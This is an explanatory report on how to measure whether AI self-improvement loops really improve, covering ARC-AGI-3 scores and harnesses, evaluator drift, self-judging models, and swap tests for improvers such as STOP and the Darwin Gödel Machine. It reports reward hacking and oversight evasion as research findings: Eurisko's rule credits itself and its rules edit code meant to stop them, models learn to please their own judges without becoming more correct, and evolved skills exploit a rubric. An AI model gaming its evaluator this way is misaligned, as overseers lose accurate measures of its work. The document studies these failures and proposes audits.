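When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in May. According to ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, GPT-6 scored 99.95 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 percent in November.

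ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the harness that suited it best, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even when they won. A low score may therefore come more from games the model never figured out than from games it learned slowly.

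Computing still costs much more than human testers do. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Success on the static puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 89.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.82 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

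### Gains from harnesses

The foundation tests models in two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the scores in percent, some of them from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
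| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard harness, at 81.2 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score without changing the model.

Such gains are legitimate, since a player that loses its reasoning after every move has trouble building on what it has tried. But they make it harder to test a self-improvement loop. If the loop rewrites the harness, better memory counts as part of its improvement. If the loop trains the weights, both frozen versions need to run in the same harness, or a change of settings could be mistaken for faster learning.

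More elaborate harnesses have done very well on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that an agent system called AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30 percent to 100 percent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what they had seen, and plan with it. This brought Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to 99 percent without changing their weights. However, the researchers used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas the human testers had only one attempt.

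The public games are also easier, and anyone can study them. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. It had also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the games, which it then tested on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Results on unseen games are better evidence, and these are now strong too. In a contest that allowed no internet access, the winning team scored 72.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal.

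Better perception is another possible source of gains. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games through the same interface once it had the right strategy. Researchers could settle the question for a particular loop by giving both frozen versions the same program for identifying objects on the grid.

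### Gains from practice on similar tasks

Training on puzzles that resemble the test is a more serious problem, because a self-improvement loop can do it efficiently. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a loop in which a model writes, solves and checks new ARC-style puzzles, then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, little in the test is unfamiliar, so the system hardly needs to learn while taking it. Like loop A in the example, this raises the starting score without necessarily making the system learn faster.

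The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to the number 3 as green in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use green for 3, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its color code. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of its score came from that knowledge.

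The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. That makes copying less useful, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of homemade games with hidden rules. Outsiders can't see enough of the leading models' training data to tell how much such training contributed to the jump between July and September.

### Objections to the measure

The formula requires a value for a system's priors, and nobody knows how to measure those in a model pretrained on much of the internet. Comparing two versions of the same system doesn't solve this, because the loop may have changed the priors. It helps to match the versions' starting scores and to test them on newly invented games with randomly assigned controls, which neither version can have learned beforehand.

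Researchers can also run loops on systems whose priors are small and known. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles and reached that score in an hour and a half. Starting from such a system would make it much clearer what the loop had added. Even then, it is hard to separate knowing the answer from knowing how to look for it. For example, the habit of trying every key once before making a plan is prior knowledge, but it also speeds up learning. This difficulty matters less for judging whether a loop has escaped the plateau than for defining intelligence, because such a general habit also reduces the practice needed in new subjects.

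The ideal quantity also can't be computed, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. The lengths in Chollet's formula can only be estimated. Counting actions or episodes is a workable but crude substitute, since one move may reveal a game's central rule while the next reveals nothing. The substitute is safer for a before-and-after comparison of two frozen versions on the same games, where this problem affects both, than for comparing games with puzzles or people with machines. The foundation also uses program length as a practical check that its games are distinct. If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

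Computation may matter more than experience. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning or calls to outside tools as actions, so a later version of a system could need fewer episodes simply because it does ten times as much reasoning per move. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. The total cost fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, though, so more reasoning per move can save money overall. Which resource matters more depends on the subject. Chess games can be simulated quickly, while a laboratory experiment can take months. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, and a test of a loop should likewise report both practice and computation, or compare practice with computation held fixed.

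A system might also improve without limit while learning inefficiently. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in training, while someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. This inefficiency did no harm because AlphaZero could generate as many games as necessary from the rules. So a loop that fails the learning-curve test hasn't necessarily reached a plateau, and the failure may hardly matter if practice is plentiful. The test is most informative for loops that depend on scarce experience, such as experiments in the physical world.

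*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. That dispute need not be settled here, because a loop benefits from learning faster whether or not that counts as intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more relevant concern, that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. A loop's developers could address this by comparing learning curves on several kinds of task, such as games, unfamiliar programming languages and simulated experiments.

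### Self-improvement loops on ARC

SOAR is a self-improvement loop in which a language model writes programs to solve puzzles, then trains on the records of its own search. ARC Prize reports that it reached up to 52 percent on ARC-AGI-1 without solutions written by people. That score doesn't show whether SOAR became a faster learner, because it measures only final performance and SOAR had practiced on puzzles of the same kind. To test this, researchers could give the original and final models new puzzles with one, two or three examples each and the same number of attempts. If the final model did as well with one example as the original did with three, it would have learned to get more from each example.

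*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that would suit the same kind of comparison. The entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an openly available model on a single graphics processor. Its agents learn each game by recording confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. One version switches after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning, and the system can record its own play as training data. Testing the weights from before and after that training in the same harness, on the same new games, would separate the effect of the training from that of the files.

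The strongest evidence that AI systems have become faster learners comes from successive commercial models rather than from an isolated loop. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.43 percent to 70.3 percent between May and November 2026, even without the provider adapter. But as with the mathematical proofs, OpenAI may have changed much else between models besides any loop it was running. ARC Prize says it is still working out how future benchmarks should evaluate recursive self-improvement.

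## Improvement of the loop's own evaluator

Lenat's program Eurisko rated its concepts and heuristics with a number called Worth. One rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, and its Worth soon reached 999, close to the maximum. Set union, for comparison, had a Worth of 650. Eurisko's rules could edit any ordinary code Lenat wrote to stop them, so he had to put a safeguard where they could not edit it.

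A protected evaluator has a cost, because a loop can improve only as far as its evaluator can tell better from worse. Suppose a judge perceives the quality of each answer with a random error of standard deviation *s*. If two answers differ in true quality by *d*, the judge picks the better one with probability

Φ(*d* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge is right 92 percent of the time when *d* is twice *s*, 64 percent when it is half of *s*, and 53 percent when it is a tenth of *s*. If a loop's candidates become more alike as they improve, an unchanging judge ends up choosing almost at random. The loop then stalls even if the proposer could have gone further.

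Letting the loop change its evaluator can remove that limit, but scores from different rounds no longer measure the same thing. Scores may rise only because the standard has become more lenient, a problem Chen and colleagues call criterion drift. In 14 of the 90 studies in their census, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

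### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Evaluators differ in how much a favorable verdict establishes:

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Tests and simulators | The output worked in the cases tried | Faults in other cases |
| Reference answers | The final answer matches a known one | Bad reasoning can reach a right answer |
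| Separate learned judge | The output resembles work that was rated highly | Convincing mistakes |
| Self-assessment | The model that wrote the output approves of it | The judge has the same blind spots as the proposer |

A 2026 survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI ranks evaluators in much the same order, from formal verifiers down to self-assessment, and finds that demonstrated improvement is stronger with higher-ranked evaluators. This pattern fits AlphaZero, which had exact game results to learn from, and R-Zero, which had only its own most common answers.

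The survey's finding is a pattern observed in the literature, not an experimental result. Chen and colleagues point out that the survey classified papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts and that its ranking is qualitative. Strong checkers exist mainly in mathematics, programming and games, where problems are plentiful, so the subject may explain part of the pattern. The knights-and-knaves experiment by Qi and colleagues is better evidence because it changed only the source of the labels.

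An evaluator's strength also depends on what it is judging. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts verifiers into six levels by where their ground truth comes from and what a verdict guarantees. A guarantee applies only within a stated domain, and the verifier should abstain elsewhere. For example, the Alvarado score, a checklist for diagnosing appendicitis, can't support a verdict about chest pain.

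Most current loops are used in fields that have strong evaluators. Of the 90 studies in the census, 65 are in fields where programs or reference answers can check the output. In 20 studies, the system's own judgment supplies at least part of the development signal. Of the 25 studies with open-ended output, only one relied on human raters alone for its audit, four on a model alone, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no audit.

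### Models that learned to judge themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a single 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write answers and grade them. The loop worked as follows:

1. The model trained on human-written instructions and answers, along with examples of grading that agreed with human rankings.
2. It wrote new prompts and several answers to each, then graded every answer on a five-point scale.
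3. Training made the highest-scoring answer to each prompt more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.
4. The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of answers that people had ranked. The judge agreed with the human ranking on 78.7 percent of pairs after the initial training, 80.4 percent after one round of self-training and 81.7 percent after two. A model trained without the human-labeled grading examples agreed on 65.1 percent, so those examples improved the judge much more than the loop did. The loop's 3-point gain was a side effect, because the loop trained the model only to write better answers. Over the same rounds the answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher.

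*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried to train the judge directly, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model graded each answer several times, then acted as a "meta-judge" by comparing two of its gradings of the same answer and picking the better one. Training on these choices taught it both to grade answers and to write them.

The judge came to agree more often with GPT-4, a stronger model. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds. Meanwhile, the meta-judge became increasingly biased toward whichever grading gave the higher score, which pushed the judge's scores toward the maximum of five. It also became more sensitive to the order of the two gradings. The loop could now train its judge, but the problem had moved to the meta-judge, which no part of the loop trained or checked.

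### Errors that the judge and the audit share

A loop's judge can accept more of its answers without the answers getting any better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems. The model answered each problem, judged its answers without seeing the correct one, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also checked the final answers against an answer key that was not used in training. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

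The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou froze the original judge, it also accepted far more of the later wrong answers, so the rise was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. In a control run that instead rewarded matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's approval was not inflated.

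Zhou's rates for one run imply that 28 percent of the accepted answers were correct at the start, compared with 21 percent of all answers. By the end, 21 percent of the accepted answers and 20 percent of all answers were correct. The judge had almost stopped selecting for correct answers, and the generation–verification gap had nearly closed even though the model had learned no mathematics.

An audit can miss this problem if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the error. Let *b* be the average amount by which the judge overrates a system's output, and let *λ* be the fraction of that bias that the audit's grader shares. If the grader has no other systematic error, the audit overstates the true gain by an average of

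*λ* × (*b*_final − *b*_start).

The value of *λ* is 0 for a grader with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. Zhou had several other models grade the answers from before and after training, so one can estimate *λ* from their acceptance rates:

| Grader | Apparent gain (points) | Approximate *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| The original judge (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 20 | 1 |
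| Qwen3, 14 billion | 15 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5 | 0.3 |
| Hidden answer key | −1 | 0 |

A larger model from the same family would have been a poor auditor. A judge from another family was better, but even Llama's verdicts showed a gain where there was none. When Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree, they still accepted 55 percent of wrong answers after training, up from 44 percent before.

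Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 percent to about 1 percent. Telling it to recompute the answer had not helped. If a judge works independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 percent here.

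The remedy works for problems the judge can solve. This judge could solve most of them because, unlike the model writing the answers, it was allowed to reason. On a problem too hard for the judge, the same rule would reject nearly every correct answer, but a loop can't improve beyond its current abilities unless answers to such problems can be judged.

How far a judge can overstate a system's accuracy also depends on the system, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, its accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. A weak judge can do the most harm in a loop with low accuracy, such as one working on very hard problems.

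### How to compare an old evaluator with a new one

Researchers can test whether a loop has improved its evaluator by saving the evaluator before and after many rounds and having both versions judge the same items. The labels should come from people or programs that played no part in the loop. Some items should be output from the newest system, because the evaluator now has to judge that output. In Zhou's experiment, a test on old answers alone would not have revealed the failure.

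Suppose the two versions agree with the labels at these rates:

| Source of the items | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% | 86% |
| Newest system | 62% | 63% |

The new evaluator is better at judging the first system's work, but hardly better at judging the newest system's. A single average over all items would hide this. Researchers should also report how often each version accepts good items and how often it accepts bad ones, because if 90 percent of the items are good, an evaluator that accepts everything is right 90 percent of the time.

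The test doesn't need many items. If the two versions give different verdicts on 15 percent of 400 items, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of √(0.15/400), or 1.9 points, so the test could detect a gain of about 4 points. The test can't include the items that the loop used to choose its new evaluator, because selection inflates scores for evaluators just as it does for agents.

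Labels for testing an evaluator are hard to get because the newest system's work is often the hardest for people to assess. Planting faults deliberately makes labeling easier. *WebGrader* (2026) adds controlled faults to copies of web applications known to work, then tests versions of a grader on the originals and the copies. It keeps a change to the grader only if the change improves validation performance, and it freezes the grader before using it to train a model. This tests the grader thoroughly on the kinds of faults that were planted, but a newly trained model may make other kinds of mistakes.

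### Loops with changing evaluators

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful system of this kind. The system searches over versions of an agent's code and divides the search into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while the search produces challenger evaluators. At the end of the epoch, the system compares all the evaluators on a fixed set of items with human or objective labels.

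The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, where *S* and *F* count its right and wrong verdicts. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 items gets about 64 percent, and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 73 percent, so a short lucky streak isn't enough to win the comparison. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. These rules guard against criterion drift in the evaluators, but Chen and colleagues note that the rules don't make the outputs graded by successive evaluators comparable.

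The strongest results are in programming. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the system evolved a code reviewer alongside the agent that wrote the code. The agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches were about equal at the same cost, but the fixed-evaluator search then stopped finding better agents while the other kept improving.

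Both agents' scores came from the benchmark's own tests, so errors that an agent shares with the reviewer can't explain the difference. However, the better search had a code reviewer as an extra source of feedback, and that reviewer also changed during the search. Comparing it with a search whose reviewer never changed would separate the two effects.

The evidence from writing scientific papers is weaker. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 percent of the papers by the system's writer, against 21.8 percent for the fixed-evaluator search at a similar cost. The system itself had evolved one of the four reviewers. Without that reviewer, the averages are 42.0 and 25.7 percent, so most of the advantage remains. But the reviewers disagreed widely. After a longer search, one accepted 86 percent of the writer's papers and another accepted 5 percent. No humans reviewed the papers,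 so nobody knows which AI reviewer was more accurate.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias in the reviewers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Their system collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of AI-written ones, while still matching 80 percent of the human decisions. But equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and this reward penalizes a reviewer for accepting an AI-written paper that deserves it.

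On Olympiad proofs, the choice of graders determined whether the system's best proof writer appeared to outscore a pipeline designed by people. The writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for the pipeline, when the panel included the system's own grader, which had evolved along with the writer. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. Even with it, the writer's lead was within the margin of error.

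#### An evaluator built from ten labelled items

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to evolve a reliable evaluator without starting from one. The loop combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw, and favors combinations that agree with ten labelled reference items. It also uses agreement over unlabelled outputs. A separate labelled set that the loop never reads serves as an audit. A second loop uses the evolved evaluator to improve an agent's skills.

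Ten items are very few for such a search. A detector that guessed at random would match all ten yes-or-no labels once in 1,024 tries, so among 1,000 such detectors there is a 62 percent chance that at least one gets all ten right. The additional safeguards are therefore essential. When the researchers removed those tied to the reference items, the evaluator became a detector that checked nothing useful.

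With the safeguards in place, the agent's held-out gain on programming, database queries and report writing was 88 to 110 percent of its gain when the same skill loop used true answers or the best available rubric. This is good evidence that a small amount of labelled data can support an evaluator for some time. In report writing, however, the evolved skills began to exploit the rubric. An independent judge caught the problem, and fixing it required another detector, so the loop still needed outside checks after the start.

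#### One model in every role

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model as the agent, the evaluator and the optimizer. In each cycle of its method, MASS, the optimizer writes a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of the model, the copies carry it out, and the evaluator compares the result with the best one so far. After repeated revisions, the model trains on the records that its own evaluator ranks highest. The updated model then takes over all three roles.

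The reference judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose verdicts were not used in the loop. The evaluator agreed with them 73 percent of the time at the start, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. As with Self-Rewarding, the training data contained only attempts at tasks, so the model got better at judging without being trained on examples of judging.

This is one of the clearest reported gains in an evaluator, but nearly all of it came in the first cycle. Two cycles are too few to tell whether the evaluator had stalled or was near the top of the scale. The figures are comparable only if all three versions judged the same pairs, because pairs that differ more in quality are easier to judge. The reference judges are language models, so rising agreement with them could partly reflect shared preferences. Human labels on a sample of the pairs would help show whether it does.

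Lee and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is probably the bottleneck in MASS. When they replaced only the evaluator with GPT-5.5, the search improved less than when they replaced the optimizer as well.

### How well models judge research

The evaluator in a loop that carries out AI research has to judge ideas before anyone has tested them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this skill with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, from which a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

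Reliable labels were hard to make. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68 percent among judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark also requires the proposals in each pair to differ by at least two points.

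Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would have a standard error of 5.2 points, and if all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60 percent on average. Fable 5 does show some sign of real skill, since its score rose from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at the maximum, and it improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time. Models that did very well on other benchmarks, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were near chance.

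Some of the errors look fixable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently had no web search. More time might well improve the judgments of both. The labels also record what researchers prefer, not which projects would succeed, so a model that predicted success better than the researchers did could get a low score. It would be a better test to run a random sample of the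 proposals and record the results, but this would be slow and expensive.

The tested models released after Fable 5 also failed to close the gap with people. All of them scored within two standard deviations of chance. Skill at solving problems evidently doesn't bring equal skill at judging proposals. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, it would be particularly hard for another model to audit.

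### Exact checkers and the choice of questions

In mathematics, a loop can improve a great deal with a fixed evaluator. Lean would apply the same rules to an enormous proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as it does to a ten-line proof. Its verdicts don't become less reliable as proofs get harder, so the loop doesn't need a better evaluator to decide whether a proof is valid.

A loop may still need a second evaluator to guide its search. When Lean rejects every attempt at a theorem, the rejections give little indication of which attempt was closest to working. AlphaZero had the same problem in chess, where the rules determine the winner only at the end of a game, so it used its network's estimate of the result to evaluate positions before then. A mathematics loop could similarly learn to estimate which partial proofs are promising, and correct its estimates whenever Lean accepts a proof.

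Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept endless proofs about the sums of particular numbers. AM, by contrast, could rate concepts but not prove anything about them. So far, people have mostly decided what is interesting. OpenAI's October results, for instance, answered problems that the company had posed. Someone also has to check that the formal version of a problem matches the original, because Lean will verify a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement.

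A loop might produce important mathematics for as long as people chose its questions, but new questions are outside data, so this would not show that the loop could continue without people. A loop that chose its own questions would need an evaluator for them. Researchers could test that evaluator by having an old and a new version rank the same unproved conjectures, then checking some years later which ones mathematicians had found useful in other proofs. Counting only how often the loop itself reused a result would be quicker, but the loop could inflate the count by citing its own trivial lemmas everywhere, much as a Eurisko heuristic added its name to other rules' discoveries.

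## Improvement of the part that makes the improvements

A loop with a sound evaluator and plenty of tasks can still stall because its improver can't find any more changes. Eurisko was in this position, since its edits to its own control loop only caused bugs. An improver that gets better might find changes that the original would have missed.

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. AlphaZero became far stronger at chess while its training procedure stayed exactly as its designers wrote it. These abilities are harder to separate in an agent that rewrites its own code, because one program both does the tasks and makes the changes, but they still take different skills. To fix a bug in a programming exercise, an agent has to understand a small piece of code and pass its tests. To improve an agent, it has to work out what many failed attempts have in common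 and then change a program so that it does better on tasks it hasn't seen. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry, where writing better poems would not make the agent better at editing its own code.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the two kinds of change as separate equations:

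*x*_{t+1} = *U*_{φ_t}(*x_t*, *D_t*) and *φ*_{t+1} = *R*(*φ_t*, *x_t*, *D_t*).

Here *x* is everything the system can do, *φ* is the improver, and *D* is the experience from round *t*. The operation *U* updates the system, and *R* updates the improver. A robot that practices grasping changes *x*. If it also detects that it has few examples of objects slipping, and collects more of them from then on, it changes *φ*. In a loop with a fixed improver, *φ* stays the same in every round.

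### The swap test

A swap test measures whether the new *φ* is better than the old one. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected audited gain when improver *I* works on starting system *s* with a given set of tasks and a given budget. The improver gain is then

*g*(*s*, *I*_late) − *g*(*s*, *I*_early).

Chen and colleagues describe a clear example of improving the improver in a system called MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of one released system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated improver. Both had the same budget, and the test data were sealed. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so the improver gain was 2.3 points.

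The scores from an ordinary run can't replace this test, because the agent and the improver change together. Suppose an early improver raises an agent from 40 to 48 percent in ten rounds, and much later in the run its successor raises the agent from 70 to 73. If the later improver would have raised the original agent from 40 to 52, it is 4 points better than the early one, and its gain in the run was smaller only because the stronger agent was harder to improve.

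Matching the two systems' scores does not solve the problem, because systems with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. This could happen if B's answers are correct but in a format that the grader rejects. If an early improver were observed on A and a later one on B, their measured gains would differ by 0.7 even though the improvers are equally good. More runs do not necessarily help. If the state of the system determines which improver it has, every run pairs that state with the same improver, so no run shows what a different improver would have done.

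Researchers more often compare a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it stays frozen. This shows whether allowing changes helped overall, but the two runs soon reach different systems. A single lucky change to the improver in round 2 could put the first run ahead for good, even if every later change was useless. The comparison would also miss a better improver that appeared only near the end, when the system had little left to gain.

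A swap test requires deciding what belongs to the improver. Han and colleagues would start both runs with the same skills and task memory, and let each improver bring its own update code and notes on how to make improvements. Those notes must not contain solutions. Chen and colleagues did not count one study as a swap test because its system inherited research notes that included parts of solutions to the new tasks.

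Han and colleagues also propose two versions of the comparison. In one, both improvers get the same recorded experience, which tests how well they use it. In the other, each gathers its own, which also tests how well they choose what to try. An improver that is better only at picking informative experiments could win the second and tie the first.

### STOP

The earliest of the language-model systems discussed here edits an improver and little else. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues began with a short program, the seed improver. It takes a solution to some problem, asks a language model for candidate improvements, scores them with a utility function and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also take its own source code as the solution to improve. Each round applies the current improver to itself:

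*I_t* = *I*_{t−1}(*û*, *I*_{t−1}, *L*),

where *L* is the language model and *û*, the meta-utility, scores an improver by the quality of the solutions it produces on a set of ordinary tasks.

The loop could rewrite the improver's code, including how it prompted the model and searched among candidates, but the model's weights and the meta-utility stayed fixed. The researchers also shaped the starting point by trying several seed prompts and keeping the one that led GPT-4 to propose the most novel changes.

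STOP included a swap test, in which Zelikman and colleagues ran the improver from each round on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an openly available model. STOP let a program rewrite its improver without breaking it, but only when the underlying model was good enough. This is a relocated failure much like Eurisko's, because the loop could not improve the model it depended on.

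The meta-utility also rewards skill at improving improvers only indirectly. It scores an improver on how much it improves ordinary solutions in one round, so an improver could score well by suiting the chosen tasks and still write poor successors.

### An archive of self-modified agents

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by some of the researchers who later wrote *Hyperagents*, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

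1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A fixed procedure shows a language model the parent's code and the record of one of its attempts, and asks for one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the resulting child on programming tasks and, if it works, adds it to the archive.

The archive keeps agents that are not currently the best, since one of them may lead to something better. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for the similar rule they used in *Hyperagents*. The chance of picking an agent with score *α* and *n* working children is proportional to

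1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *α*_mid))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α*_mid is the average score of the three best agents. If that average is 0.30, an agent that scores 0.30 and already has three children gets a weight of 0.125. An agent that scores 0.20 and has none gets 0.27, so the rule is about twice as likely to pick it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit the agent's code, including its tools, but not the language model, the tests, the rule for picking parents or the procedure in step 2. Much of the reasoning happens in that procedure. People wrote its prompt, which includes the problem's private tests, their results, and an instruction to look for improvements that would work on any code repository.

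In 80 rounds, the best agent's score on 50 training tasks from Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. An agent also needs programming skill to carry out step 3, so these gains are some evidence that later agents were better improvers. But this evidence is indirect, and the developers mainly compared runs in which the improver changed with runs in which it was frozen.

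### Judging an agent by its descendants

The rule for picking parents relies on high-scoring agents having good children, but Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that a coding agent's benchmark score can diverge from its descendants' results. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, presented at ICLR in 2026, estimates how well an agent's descendants perform and uses this to decide which agents to develop further. They call this quantity *clade-level metaproductivity*, after the biological term "clade", which means an ancestor and all its descendants.

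Suppose agent P scores 50 percent and its three children score 48, 49 and 51. Agent Q scores 44 percent, and its children score 50, 55 and 58. Q's children average 54 percent and P's average 49, so selection by descendants' scores favors Q, even though P has the higher score of its own and would win if agents were selected on that.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds a better way to choose which agent edits itself next. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrite their own code. A swap test would have two agents, P and Q, each modify the same third agent. The scores of an agent's descendants are closer to what this test measures than the agent's own score is, but they don't separate the improver from its starting point. Q's children inherit Q's code, so they may do well because Q was easy to improve rather than because it was good at making improvements.

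Zhang and colleagues use a related measure in *Hyperagents* to choose which agents to move to a new field. It subtracts the agent's own score from each descendant's and discounts the difference by a factor of 0.6 for every generation between them. An agent that scores 0.30, with a child at 0.40 and grandchildren at 0.50 and 0.35, gets

(0.6 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.05) / 3 = 0.05.

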